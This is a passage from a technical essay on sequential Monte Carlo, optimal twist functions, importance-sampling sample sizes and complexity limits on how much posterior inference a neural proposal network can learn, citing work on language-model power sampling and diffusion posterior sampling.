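The locally optimal proposal is sometimes very easy to compute. In the main example of *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo*, each piece is normally distributed around 0.9 times the previous one, and each observation is the current piece plus fading traces of earlier pieces and some noise. The locally optimal proposal is then a normal distribution centred halfway between the value predicted from the previous piece and the observation minus those traces.

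If there is no such formula, ordinary code can approximate the proposal with a small sampler inside the main one. For each particle, the program draws M candidates for the next piece from a simple distribution, weights them, picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and passes on the average weight. The method remains exact in the limit of many particles. As M grows, its accuracy approaches that of the locally optimal proposal, but each particle takes M times the computation. According to the tutorial, some variants outperform ordinary sequential Monte Carlo even when the ordinary version uses M times as many particles. Approximating the locally optimal proposal therefore doesn't require a network, and the search can stay visible in the code.

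But sampling perfectly from the locally optimal proposal still doesn't produce draws from the posterior. Later observations can reveal that an early piece was wrong, and by then the program can only reweight and resample the particles it has. To avoid this, the distribution of partial samples at stage t should already match the final posterior. Bayes' rule gives

p(x₁…ₜ | y₁…ₙ) = p(x₁…ₜ, y₁…ₜ) · p(yₜ₊₁…ₙ | x₁…ₜ) / p(y₁…ₙ)

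The first factor is the prior times the likelihood so far, which is the usual intermediate target before normalization. The correction it needs is

ψₜ(x₁…ₜ) = p(yₜ₊₁…ₙ | x₁…ₜ)

the probability of all future observations given the partial sample. This is the optimal *twist function*, a score for how well a partial sample can still be completed to fit the data. One can compute it backwards from ψₙ = 1 with

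ψₜ₋₁(x₁…ₜ₋₁) = Σ p(xₜ | x₁…ₜ₋₁) · p(yₜ | x₁…ₜ) · ψₜ(x₁…ₜ)

where the sum runs over all values of xₜ. Written out in full, it is a sum over every possible completion. At the start, before any piece has been chosen, ψ₀ is p(y), the intractable normalizing constant.

The *globally optimal* proposal weights each possible next piece by the twist:

q(xₜ | x₁…ₜ₋₁) = p(xₜ | x₁…ₜ₋₁) · p(yₜ | x₁…ₜ) · ψₜ(x₁…ₜ) / ψₜ₋₁(x₁…ₜ₋₁)

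If we multiply these probabilities over all n stages, the twists cancel except for ψ₀, leaving the prior times the likelihood, divided by p(y). The partial draws together make one draw from the posterior, so a single particle is enough and resampling is unnecessary. Premise 1 also holds for sequential Monte Carlo, provided that "best" refers to the whole run. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* notes that computing the optimal twists may be as difficult as finding the posterior.

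The network's inputs determine which of the two proposals is the training target. Paige and Wood's loss, the average of −log q, is lowest when q is the conditional distribution of the next piece given those inputs. If the inputs are the partial sample and all the observations, the target is the globally optimal proposal. If the observations are included only up to the current stage, the target is the locally optimal proposal, and the outer loop must handle unexpected later observations.

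### An easy twist and a hard one

The optimal twist always looks ahead, but sometimes this takes very little work. Consider a random walk of ten steps, each up or down with equal probability, and suppose we observe only that it ends four places above its start. It must have gone up seven times and down three times. The twist after t steps is the number of ways to arrange the remaining steps correctly, divided by 2¹⁰⁻ᵗ. The ratios simplify, and the optimal proposal is to go up with probability

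(up-steps still needed) / (steps left)

This probability is 7/10 at the start. Walks drawn from this proposal always end in the right place and are exact draws from the posterior, whereas an unguided walk ends in the right place 12% of the time. The proposal accounts for all future steps using a count and a division.

The 20-bit string is at the other extreme. Suppose the program builds the string one bit at a time and compares g(x) with y only at the end. There is no new observation during the first 19 bits, so the locally optimal proposal guesses them at random. It then picks the right last bit if the first 19 happen to be correct, so it succeeds once in 524,288 attempts on average, only twice as often as blind proposing. Resampling along the way doesn't help, because all the partial strings have equal weight.

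The optimal twist for a prefix of t bits is 2⁻⁽²⁰⁻ᵗ⁾ if the prefix is the beginning of the true string, and zero otherwise, so it is positive exactly when the prefix can be completed. Anyone who can compute it can find the string with twenty evaluations, by trying 0 for each bit in order and changing it to 1 if the twist is zero.

The first of these evaluations must already determine whether any of the 524,288 strings beginning with 0 produces y, even though each step would look small if an outer loop logged it. Dividing a draw into many small network calls therefore doesn't by itself reduce the work inside each call.

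In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train networks to approximate twists for text. They start from a language model p₀ and a potential φ, a score for complete texts that might come from a classifier or a model of human preferences. The target is proportional to p₀ times φ. The optimal twist for a prefix is the average of φ over completions sampled from p₀. To propose the next token (a word or part of one), the program multiplies each token's probability under p₀ by the twist of the extended prefix, then normalizes over the vocabulary. This is practical because a transformer can output the twists for every possible next token in one pass.

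Zhao and colleagues train the twists by raising the log twist on prefixes from the target and lowering it on prefixes that the current approximation produces too often. The estimates of the normalizing constant stay unbiased even when the twists are inaccurate, as long as the final weights use the true φ. Inaccurate twists do require more samples, because the network then does less of the looking ahead. The method worked for generating reviews with a chosen sentiment, filling in missing text, and finding undesirable outputs for safety testing.

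### The same function in control theory

Control theorists know the globally optimal proposal under another name. For any distribution q over trajectories x,

E over q of [ −log p(y | x) ] + KL( q ‖ p(x) ) = −log p(y) + KL( q ‖ p(x | y) )

The left side is a control problem. The prior p(x) describes how the system moves without steering, −log p(y | x) is the penalty on a trajectory, and the KL divergence is the penalty for steering away from the prior. On the right, only the last term depends on q, and it reaches its minimum, zero, when q is the posterior. So the best way to steer is to sample from the posterior, and the minimum total penalty is −log p(y). In the random-walk example, an unsteered walk ends in the required place 12% of the time, so the minimum is 2.1 nats.

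Kappen and Ruiz (2015), in *Adaptive importance sampling for control and inference*, review the equivalence for noisy systems in continuous time. The control u pushes the system in the same directions as the noise, and the cost includes ½u² at each moment. Averaged over trajectories, this quadratic cost equals the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled systems. If ψ(t, x) is the average of exp(−cost) over uncontrolled trajectories from state x at time t, the lowest expected cost from there on is −log ψ, and the optimal control pushes in the direction that increases log ψ. Under that control, every trajectory has the same total cost, including the importance-sampling correction, so the weights have zero variance.

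*Path Integral Control and State Dependent Feedback* (2014) gives upper and lower bounds on the variance of the weights, and shows that sampling approaches the optimum as the control does. The equivalence between optimal control and optimal sampling applies only when the control enters the equations linearly and its cost is quadratic and matched to the noise.

Kappen and Ruiz used the connection to learn controllers by training them as importance samplers. In one test, a controller had to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. It represented the push for each combination of angle and speed on a 20-by-40 grid, and each training step used 500 simulated trajectories. The controller learned to do both, and the effective sample size rose to about 80% of the number of samples drawn. Training fluctuated a lot even on this small problem.

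Zhao and colleagues explain the same relationship for language models. If the potential is φ = exp(βr), where r is a reward for the finished text, then the log of the optimal twist, divided by β, is the *soft value* of a prefix as Levine defined it in 2018. An ordinary value is the reward of the best possible continuation. A soft value lies between the average reward and the best one, and moves toward the best as β increases. For example, if a prefix has two equally likely continuations with rewards of 1 and 0, its soft value is 0.51 for β = 0.1, 0.62 for β = 1 and 0.93 for β = 10.

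A good sequential proposal plans in the sense that it chooses each piece according to how the sequence will turn out many steps later, and a developer who trains it is solving a reinforcement-learning problem with a KL penalty. But this equivalence only specifies which function the network should compute, and leaves open how the network computes it. The random walk, for example, needs no search. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the optimal twist is the expected value of φ when the base model generates the rest of the sequence, so it is a prediction about a fixed process.

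The "actions" here are also choices about the next part of an explanation, and the "reward" is agreement with the observations. The mathematics doesn't give the network a preference about events outside the query. But if the unknowns are actions in the world and the observation is that some task succeeded, the posterior is a distribution over successful courses of action. Sampling from it is then planning in the ordinary sense, whichever algorithm draws the samples.

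### A learned locally optimal proposal

In *Inference-Time Scaling of Discrete Diffusion Models*, Ou, Pani and Li (2025) trained a network as a locally optimal proposal to steer a pretrained discrete diffusion model towards texts with a high reward r. Their model starts with every token masked and fills in the text over many steps. At each step, the locally optimal proposal is proportional to the pretrained model's probability for the next, less masked text times exp(r). Normalizing it would require running the reward model on every possible next text, which is far too slow.

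They tried two approximations. One uses the gradient of the reward at the current text to estimate the reward of nearby texts. The other trains a network with the log-variance loss from the previous section, plus a small auxiliary network that reduces noise in training by estimating the average log weight at each step.

Their main language experiment used toxic text because the pretrained model rarely produces it and a classifier can score it. They generated 300 samples per method from 15 prompts. The sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) runs in the table used eight particles. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another language model, GPT2-XL, and lower is better.

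| Method | Toxic | Toxic by a second classifier | Perplexity | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, one draw | 0.8% | 5.2% | 121.1 | 56% |
| Learned proposal, one draw | 63.7% | 75.7% | 131.9 | 53% |
| SMC, pretrained model as proposal | 26.7% | 40.0% | 132.3 | 57% |
| SMC, gradient proposal | 95.0% | 86.3% | 132.1 | 57% |
| SMC, learned proposal | 100.0% | 99.7% | 147.6 | 44% |

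Generating eight texts and keeping the most toxic one gave only 6.3%. Better proposals made a large difference with the same number of particles, and the learned proposal accounted for most of the improvement even without an outer loop, though it also reduced variety. A high reward does not show that the sampling is accurate, since a sampler that always returned the same toxic sentence would score 100% too. The small synthetic tests are more informative because they also measured the distance between the samples and the target. SMC with the learned proposal came closest, though again with less diverse samples.

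The learned proposal generated DNA sequences with higher predicted activity than the pretrained one did, but they resembled natural DNA slightly less. In text-to-image generation, it outperformed the other methods with all three reward models.

The proposal is only locally optimal, but its target can include some look-ahead. When the reward is defined only for finished outputs, Ou and colleagues estimate the reward of a partial output by sampling several completions from the pretrained model and averaging their rewards. This average is a crude substitute for the log of the optimal twist, because the optimal twist is the average of exp(r), not of r. If one completion in a hundred has a reward of 10 and the others have 0, the average reward is 0.1, whereas the log of the optimal twist is 5.4. The average reward therefore undervalues partial outputs that only rarely lead to a very high reward.

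During training, explicit code samples the completions, and anyone can inspect them. But the trained network has to predict their average reward in a single pass to match a target that contains it. So even a proposal that is optimal for only one step can end up doing the look-ahead itself, if the developers build look-ahead into the intermediate targets.

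## What an imperfect proposal costs in extra samples

If a network can't propose from the posterior, the outer loop can compensate by drawing more samples. How much inference the loop can take over depends on how quickly the required number of samples grows as the proposal gets worse. For proposals that draw a complete candidate in a single step, this number grows exponentially with the KL divergence from posterior to proposal, which Paige and Wood's loss reduces.

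### The exponential law

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that importance sampling needs about exp(L) samples, where L is the KL divergence of the posterior from the proposal q, in nats. Each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. If the log ratio of posterior to proposal is close to its average, L, for nearly all draws from the posterior, then q gives the explanations that matter about exp(L) times too little probability, and only about one draw from q in exp(L) lands among them.

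The theorem has two halves. Let ‖f‖ be the root mean square of a function f under the posterior. With exp(L + t) samples, the average absolute error in estimating the mean of f is at most

‖f‖ · ( exp(−t/4) + 2 √P(log ratio > L + t/2) )

where P is a probability over posterior draws. With only exp(L − t) samples, the chance that the estimate of p(y) reaches a fraction 1 − δ of its true value is at most

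exp(−t/2) + P(log ratio ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − δ)

so the estimate is very probably too low once t is large compared with the fluctuations of the log ratio. Chatterjee and Diaconis also prove a version for self-normalized estimates. They did not try to make the bounds tight.

In the 20-bit problem, exp(L) exactly equals the expected number of draws until the true string appears. A proposal that gets k bits right and guesses the others has a divergence L of (20 − k) · ln 2, so both quantities are 2²⁰⁻ᵏ. The log ratio can't fluctuate because the posterior contains only one string. The probability that the true string has appeared is about 63% after exp(L) draws and about 99% after five times as many.

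Small errors add up in large problems. Suppose that under the posterior, 1,000 independent coins each land heads with probability 0.75, but the proposal treats them as fair. The divergence is only 0.13 nats per coin, but the total is 131 nats, which requires about 10⁵⁷ samples. The variance formula would give 10⁹⁷, and Chatterjee and Diaconis consider variance a poor guide for this reason. As problems get longer, a one-shot proposal has to become more accurate on each piece to keep the number of samples constant.

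Some crude proposals need few samples, however. Chatterjee and Diaconis give the example of a random path across a square grid from one corner to the opposite one, moving only up or right. A 100-by-100 grid has about 9 × 10⁵⁸ such paths, and the target makes them all equally likely. The proposal flips a fair coin at every step until the path reaches the top or right edge, after which the rest of the path is forced. For this proposal exp(L) is only about 4.4, so a few hundred samples are plenty.

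The law fails when the log ratio varies a lot. In the earlier example, where the posterior has two equal peaks and the proposal matches only the right-hand one, the law gives 2 × 10¹⁵ samples, but it takes around 10³¹ draws to reach the left-hand peak. The law uses the divergence of 35.3 nats, which is the average of a log ratio of −0.7 at the right-hand peak and 71.3 at the left-hand one. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) showed in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, in a series of ever harder problems with n samples for each, the relative error tends to zero if and only if the ratio p(x | y) / q(x), for x drawn from the posterior, becomes negligible compared with n. The number of samples must therefore exceed the ratio at nearly every explanation the posterior favours.

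Even a proposal with a tiny divergence from the posterior can need many samples to estimate the probability of a rare event. The independent proposal for the linked pair has a divergence of only 0.008 nats. But the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of the double yes to within a small percentage depends, by Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem, on the divergence from the posterior *conditioned on that event*. That divergence is 13.8 nats, which corresponds to about a million samples.

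It is also hard to tell from the samples whether there are enough of them. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests dividing the number of samples by the exponential of the KL divergence between their normalized weights and equal weights. This divergence measures how unequal the weights of the existing samples are, so the one-peak proposal would get a perfect score.

### When a more expensive proposal pays for itself

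The law makes it possible to compare work inside the proposal with work outside it. The cost model below is simple arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose one run of the proposal costs c, evaluating its candidate costs e, and the remaining divergence is D(c). When the exponential law holds, the total cost of a query is roughly

(c + e) · exp(D(c))

Doubling the computation per sample is worthwhile if it more than halves the number of samples needed, which means lowering the natural logarithm of that number by more than ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If evaluation takes most of the computation, the proposal can use much more before the total per sample doubles. When a candidate takes a hundred times as much computation to evaluate as to propose, doubling the proposal's computation adds about 1% to the total per sample and is worthwhile if it lowers the logarithm by 0.01 nats.

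How much computation helps depends on the problem. Suppose each bit of g can be computed in one step from y and the bits before it, and checking a finished string takes 20 steps.

| Bits worked out inside the proposal | Steps per sample | Expected samples | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |
| 10 | 30 | 1,024 | 30,720 |
| 15 | 35 | 32 | 1,120 |
| 20 | 40 | 1 | 40 |

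Each step done inside the proposal adds at most 5% to the computation per sample and halves the number of samples needed. Guessing takes more than 500,000 times as much computation as doing every step inside the proposal.

If brute force is the only way to find the right string for g, the proposal can test m random strings internally, return the right one if it comes up, and otherwise return another string at random. It then succeeds with probability (m + 1)/2²⁰, and each sample takes m + 1 evaluations, including the one in the outer loop. The expected total is therefore 2²⁰ evaluations for every m. Doubling the evaluations per sample removes 0.69 nats, which halves the expected number of samples and leaves the total unchanged. A search that never tests the same string twice would halve the expected total, but the outer loop could do the same by keeping a list of failures.

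Many real problems probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the divergence falls as a power of computation, D(c) = K/cᵃ, and evaluating a sample takes little computation. Total computation is then lowest when D = 1/a. With a = 0.25, for example, the best proposal has a divergence of 4 nats, and the outer loop needs about 55 samples. If a harder problem doubles K, the best proposal uses 16 times as much computation, but the outer loop still needs about 55 samples, so under this assumption all of the added difficulty is handled by the proposal.

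These calculations describe design pressure, the incentive for developers to choose larger or deeper proposals. This incentive is strong where structured iteration beats blind sampling, and close to zero where the only method is to try one candidate after another. It can weaken when waiting time matters, because samples can run in parallel while the steps of an iterative calculation must run in sequence.

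This comparison doesn't affect what training favors, because the usual loss doesn't include c or e. If a network of fixed size can run 31 internal tests per pass, using them on the brute-force problem multiplies its chance of success by 32 and lowers the loss by 3.5 nats. Gradient descent would favor running these tests inside the network even though the outer loop could run them at least as efficiently.

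### Checking partial answers

The exponential law applies to samplers that judge only complete candidates. Suppose instead that the outer program can check the string after every few bits, keep the part that is right, and guess the next part. Even if all the guesses are blind, the number of draws falls sharply:

| Bits guessed between checks | Number of checkpoints | Expected draws |
|---|---|---|
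| 20 | 1 | 1,048,576 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,048 |
| 5 | 4 | 128 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |

The total divergence D is 13.9 nats in every row. Splitting it over s stages reduces the number of samples needed from exp(D) to roughly s · exp(D/s), because the program samples each stage separately and the sample counts add instead of multiplying. Sequential Monte Carlo can achieve a similar reduction when its intermediate targets are informative.

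This also changes the conclusion about the g whose bits come one at a time. Internal computation had such a large advantage there because the outer loop could check only whole strings. If developers know how each bit follows from the earlier ones, they can write that check into the outer loop, and 40 blind guesses will then find the string. Internal iteration therefore saves the most computation on structure that training can discover but developers don't know how to write down.

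If only the whole string can be checked, intermediate targets don't reduce the number of samples needed. *Elements of Sequential Monte Carlo* describes *likelihood tempering*, which creates intermediate targets by raising the likelihood to a power that increases from 0 to 1. Tempering can help when near misses have some likelihood, but in the 20-bit problem the likelihood is 0 or 1, and raising it to any positive power leaves it unchanged.

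### Coverage

Recent work on language models studies this need for extra samples under the name *coverage*. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of a response's target probability to its probability under the base model, the pretrained model the sampler starts from. It is the same M that governs the independence sampler, and it is never smaller than exp(L). In the 20-bit problem with blind proposals, both equal 2²⁰.

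Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi proved in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) that poor coverage can make a task computationally infeasible. In their setting, a learner must find responses with a high reward while staying close to the base model. It can access the model only by drawing samples, each of which comes with a list of numerical features. In the worst case, the learner needs a number of samples proportional to the coverage coefficient, up to a limit that is exponential in 1/β, where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the base model. It can avoid this only by requesting the reward of at least an eighth of all possible responses. The proof uses a case with a single good response, unknown to the learner, that the base model rarely produces. The learner can either draw samples until that response appears or search without guidance through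 a space of possible adjustments to the model, which takes time exponential in the number of features.

The SpannerSampling algorithm matches this bound up to polynomial factors. The number of reward labels it needs doesn't depend on coverage, so more sampling can replace expensive feedback. In this setting, no algorithm that explores only with trained models of the given class, and returns such a model, can be efficient in both feedback and computation, even if coverage is good. SpannerSampling can be efficient in both because it runs rejection sampling around the base model each time it produces a response. An outer loop can therefore make a real difference, but it needs more samples when the base model's coverage is worse. The lower bound applies to algorithms that treat the model as a black box, which is also how an outer loop treats its proposal.

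Coverage can be far better for single steps than for whole responses. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) note that the largest ratio for a response of H steps can be 2ᴴ or more even when no single step has a ratio above 2. A sampler that evaluates each step can then be exponentially faster than one that evaluates only finished responses. But it is exact only with the true value of every partial response. These values are the optimal twist function, which in practice a network has to estimate.

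### Errors in the value estimates

Small errors in those estimates can accumulate. In one of Rohatgi and colleagues' examples, the base model writes random strings of the letters a, b and c, and the target excludes every string that contains a c. If the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the last letter is an a, the step-by-step sampler writes an a with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5. In a string of 10,000 letters, it writes about 5,238 a's on average instead of 5,000. The standard deviation is only 50, so its output hardly overlaps with the target. In general, the distance from the target grows with the size of the error times the square root of the string length, until it levels off.

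Their remedy, an algorithm called VGB, is to let the sampler backtrack. VGB walks on the tree of all partial responses. Half the time it stays where it is. Otherwise it does one of two things:

- it adds a particular next piece, with probability proportional to the base model's probability for that piece times the estimated value of the longer response;
- it deletes the last piece, with probability proportional to the estimated value of the current response.

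In the long run, the walk crosses each link of the tree equally often in both directions. A finished response has only one link, and if the program checks finished responses exactly, the weight of that link is the base probability times the true score. The walk therefore visits finished responses in the right proportions even if the estimates for partial responses are wrong. If every estimate is within a constant factor of the truth, VGB needs on the order of H³ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, and a modified version needs on the order of H². Sampling blindly could take exponentially many steps.

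An outer loop can correct a faulty guide with a moderate number of extra samples, provided the guide's estimates are always within a bounded factor of the true values. Uninformative guides don't meet this condition. In the 20-bit problem, the true value of a wrong prefix is zero, so no positive estimate is within a constant factor of it.

*The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) shows that the remaining overhead is largely unavoidable. When value estimates have bounded error, some target distributions over n-bit strings require at least about n² value queries to sample accurately with any algorithm, ignoring logarithmic factors. With exact values, 2n queries would be enough. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for sequential Monte Carlo with a model that scores partial responses, and a limit that applies to every method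 of this kind.

In one small experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues trained a language model on balanced brackets and then gave it unusual openings made up entirely of the rarer bracket type. With the same number of calls to the base model, none of the tested settings of two common samplers beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. In another small experiment, they asked Qwen-2.5-0.5B to write test cases for a Python function. VGB reduced the error in the distribution of test-case lengths from 92 to 70 compared with the step-by-step sampler, but did no better on the distribution of data types. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benefits require more computation. *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (2026) extends backtracking to continuous outputs such as images and keeps the target exact despite errors in the verifier. It too reports that such errors can slow the walk down, and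 that the computation needed for evaluation can cancel the gains when the budget is small.

### Sampling around an unchanged language model

The most direct way to test how much an outer loop can do is to leave the network unchanged. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) does this by running Metropolis-Hastings around pretrained language models, with no further training and no external check on the answers. The target is the *power distribution*, proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability for a whole text and α is 4. This distribution favors likely texts more strongly than the model does. In Bayesian terms, the prior is p(x) and the likelihood is p(x)^(α−1).

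Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the model's temperature, which raises the probability of each next token to a power. Suppose a model writes only three two-letter texts: "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with probability 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the model starts with "b" 84% of the time, because "b" is the more likely first letter. Samples from the corresponding power distribution start with "a" 61% of the time, because "ab" is the most likely text, so choosing the first letter correctly requires looking ahead. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) shows that the correct next-token probabilities contain a sum over all possible continuations, which plays the role of the optimal twist.

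Karan and Du's program builds the text in 16 blocks of up to 192 tokens. After adding a block, it takes ten Metropolis-Hastings steps. Each one picks a random position in the text so far, has the low-temperature model rewrite everything after it, and accepts or rejects the result. The blocks serve as intermediate targets. They compared the method with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they ran on competition mathematics. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics (MATH500), programming (HumanEval) and science questions (GPQA):

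| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and did better on programming. But low temperature alone, which needs no outer loop, accounts for 19 of the 25 points gained on MATH500. With many answers per problem, power sampling also solved more problems than GRPO, whose answers were less varied. It generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Under the exponential law, using that many tokens for independent complete answers would cover a divergence of only 2.2 nats.

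Later work has reduced the computation this takes. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same distribution with sequential Monte Carlo. It ran 7 to 40 times faster than Metropolis-Hastings and matched or beat it in 13 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, observe that the power distribution differs from the base model mainly at a few clusters of tokens where the model is uncertain. Rewriting from a random position therefore wastes most of the computation, so their sampler concentrates its moves on these clusters.

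But these programs probably do not sample from their stated target. In Karan and Du's own tests, the first two steps per block raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, the next eight added at most 3 to 4 more, and further steps made little difference. Accuracy also barely changed for values of α above 2. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that the samplers work as a search for likely texts and that the power distribution itself does not explain the gains. In its test of Power-SMC, 64 particles were equivalent to only about 8 equally weighted ones after 64 tokens. The outer loop is still useful as a search, and people can inspect it, but the guarantee of exactness is of little use for a run this short.

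The gains also don't carry over to every task. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied Karan and Du's method to Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling got 10.0% right, the same as ordinary sampling and slightly less than the 11.1% from always choosing the most likely token. On 30 problems from 2025, it got 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always choosing the most likely token. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. The model may rarely produce correct solutions to such problems, it may not assign them higher probability than wrong ones, or ten steps may be too few to find them. More steps would help if correct solutions are rare or ten steps are too few, and the number needed would depend on the model's coverage. But if the model assigns higher probability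 to wrong solutions, a sampler that follows its probabilities more accurately will return more of them.

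## When no affordable network can propose from the posterior

Premise 3 holds that hard posteriors need a lot of query-specific computation. Complexity theory supports this, but it also shows that some posteriors need more computation than any network could perform. Training can't teach a network a calculation that is too large for it. The argument therefore depends on a narrower set of queries, where iteration helps and a network can still do the computation required.

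### Inference can encode any logic puzzle

Cooper showed in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. A Bayesian network is a model that draws its variables in order, each with probabilities that depend on a few earlier ones. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, and an NP-hard problem is at least as hard as all of them.

The proof uses *satisfiability*, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. The model sets each of the formula's n variables by a fair coin flip and then evaluates the formula. The probability that the formula is true is the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2ⁿ, so it is positive exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

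Running the model forward ten thousand times estimates this probability to within about a percentage point. Estimation becomes hard when we condition on the result. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that estimating a posterior probability is NP-hard, even if the estimate may be wrong by any fixed amount below one half. To see why, suppose a program can estimate, with an error below one half, the probability that x₁ is true given that the formula is true. It sets x₁ to true if the estimate is above one half and to false otherwise. With an error that small, it never picks an impossible value over a possible one, so if the formula had a satisfying assignment, it still has one. The program repeats this for each remaining variable, and after n estimates it has an assignment that satisfies the formula if any assignment does.

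Drawing samples is no easier. Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1986 that approximate sampling and approximate counting are equivalent for *self-reducible* problems, in which fixing one variable leaves a smaller problem of the same kind. Given a sampler, we can estimate the fraction of solutions with each value of x₁, fix the more common value, and repeat with the next variable. Dividing 1 by the product of the estimated fractions for the fixed values estimates the number of solutions. With 100 variables, 10,000 draws per variable give the count to within about 10%. Conversely, we can sample solutions if we can count them, by choosing each variable's value with probability proportional to the number of solutions it leaves. So if a network sampled well from the posterior and from the smaller problems, we could use it to estimate p(y), the intractable sum, even if it couldn't compute the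 probability of its own draws.

### A good proposal for every formula

Making a network larger probably would not let it learn to propose satisfying assignments for every formula, because success would contradict a widely held belief about computation. Let n now be the length of the formula in bits.

1. With a uniform prior over assignments and the observation that the formula is true, the posterior is uniform over the satisfying assignments.
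2. Suppose that for each n there is a network, of size polynomial in n, that proposes a satisfying assignment with probability at least 1/2 for every satisfiable formula of that length. A near-perfect proposal would do much better.
3. The outer loop draws n + 1 assignments and checks each. If the formula is satisfiable, they all fail with probability at most 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾.
4. There are at most 2ⁿ formulas of length n, so the chance that a random set of draws fails for any satisfiable one is at most 1/2. Some fixed set of random numbers must therefore work for all of them, and we can store it with the weights.
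5. This gives a polynomial-size circuit that decides satisfiability for each length. Problems with such circuits make up the class P/poly. Every problem in NP translates into satisfiability, so all of NP would be in P/poly.
6. Karp and Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level. The hierarchy sorts problems by how often they alternate between "there is" and "for every", as in asking whether there is a move such that, for every reply, there is a winning answer. After a collapse, two levels of alternation could express any larger fixed number.

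Most complexity theorists believe that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. If they are right, no such family of networks exists. The same reasoning applies if the proposal succeeds with probability 1/n or 1/n², because the outer loop can make up for that with polynomially many more draws. So for some formulas, even a polynomial-size proposal combined with a polynomial number of draws is not enough.

Better training doesn't help either, since P/poly puts no limit on the computation used to find the weights. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) emphasize this point in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* for models that generate text one symbol at a time. They construct a distribution over strings, each a formula followed by a satisfying assignment. Scoring a finished string is easy, but predicting the first bit after the formula can be as hard as satisfiability. For example,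 any formula can be extended with a new first variable so that the new formula is true exactly when the new variable is true and the others satisfy the old formula, or when all the variables are false. The new formula always has a solution, but the solution's first bit can be 1 only if the old formula is satisfiable. Lin and colleagues prove that, unless NP is in P/poly, no compact, efficient model can approximate even the nonzero probabilities to within a constant factor.

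They also show that models which write hidden text before the visible text can represent more distributions. Such a model could choose an assignment in the hidden text and then write a formula that the assignment satisfies. This doesn't help a proposal, which has to start from the formula it is given.

### Typical queries can be hard too

One objection is that typical queries may be easy even if the worst cases are hard. The proofs above need only a few difficult formulas, and practical solvers handle many large ones. Lin and colleagues note that most questions about the average difficulty of NP-complete problems remain open.

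*Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) proves a hardness result for typical observations when the prior is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in small steps. The observation is a set of m noisy measurements of the image. If one-way functions exist, then for some of these models every posterior sampler that is approximately right for 90% of observations takes more than polynomial time. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical outputs, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist.

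The proof uses the 20-bit problem with longer strings. The model draws a random string s and outputs s together with f(s), where f is a one-way function. Generating such pairs is easy, but sampling s given f(s) means inverting f. The difficult part is ensuring that a polynomial-size network can remove noise from these outputs when nothing has been observed. Gupta and colleagues therefore encode each bit of f(s) in a number that lies on one of two fine grids, offset by half a step. Heavy noise blurs both grids into the same bell curve, so the network can ignore f. When the noise is light, the network can round to the nearest valid output.

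If some one-way function takes exponential time to invert, posterior sampling can take time exponential in m. Rejection sampling, which generates images until one matches the measurements, is then close to the best possible method, and sequential Monte Carlo would need exponentially many particles. Training pairs for such a problem take almost no compute to generate, and the true posterior minimizes the loss, but no network of practical size comes close to that optimum.

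This counters the claim that hardness is always confined to rare inputs, but Gupta and colleagues designed the distribution for the proof. They acknowledge promising results from heuristic samplers on ordinary photographs and medical scans, which don't contain one-way functions in any obvious way.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

The results so far allow a network to have more layers for longer inputs, but a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, usually has a fixed number of layers. This limits how many calculations it can do in sequence in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a fixed-depth transformer whose numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve only problems in TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve using gates that compare the number of their inputs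 equal to 1 with a threshold.

TC⁰ probably excludes some very simple iterative tasks. Suppose the input is a long list of ways to rearrange five objects, and the task is to find where each object ends up. A program can do this by applying the rearrangements one at a time. If TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as most theorists conjecture, no fixed-depth transformer of this kind can do the task for lists of every length. The task doesn't need one layer per item, though, since combining neighbouring rearrangements in pairs halves the list each round, and ten rounds are enough for a list of a thousand.

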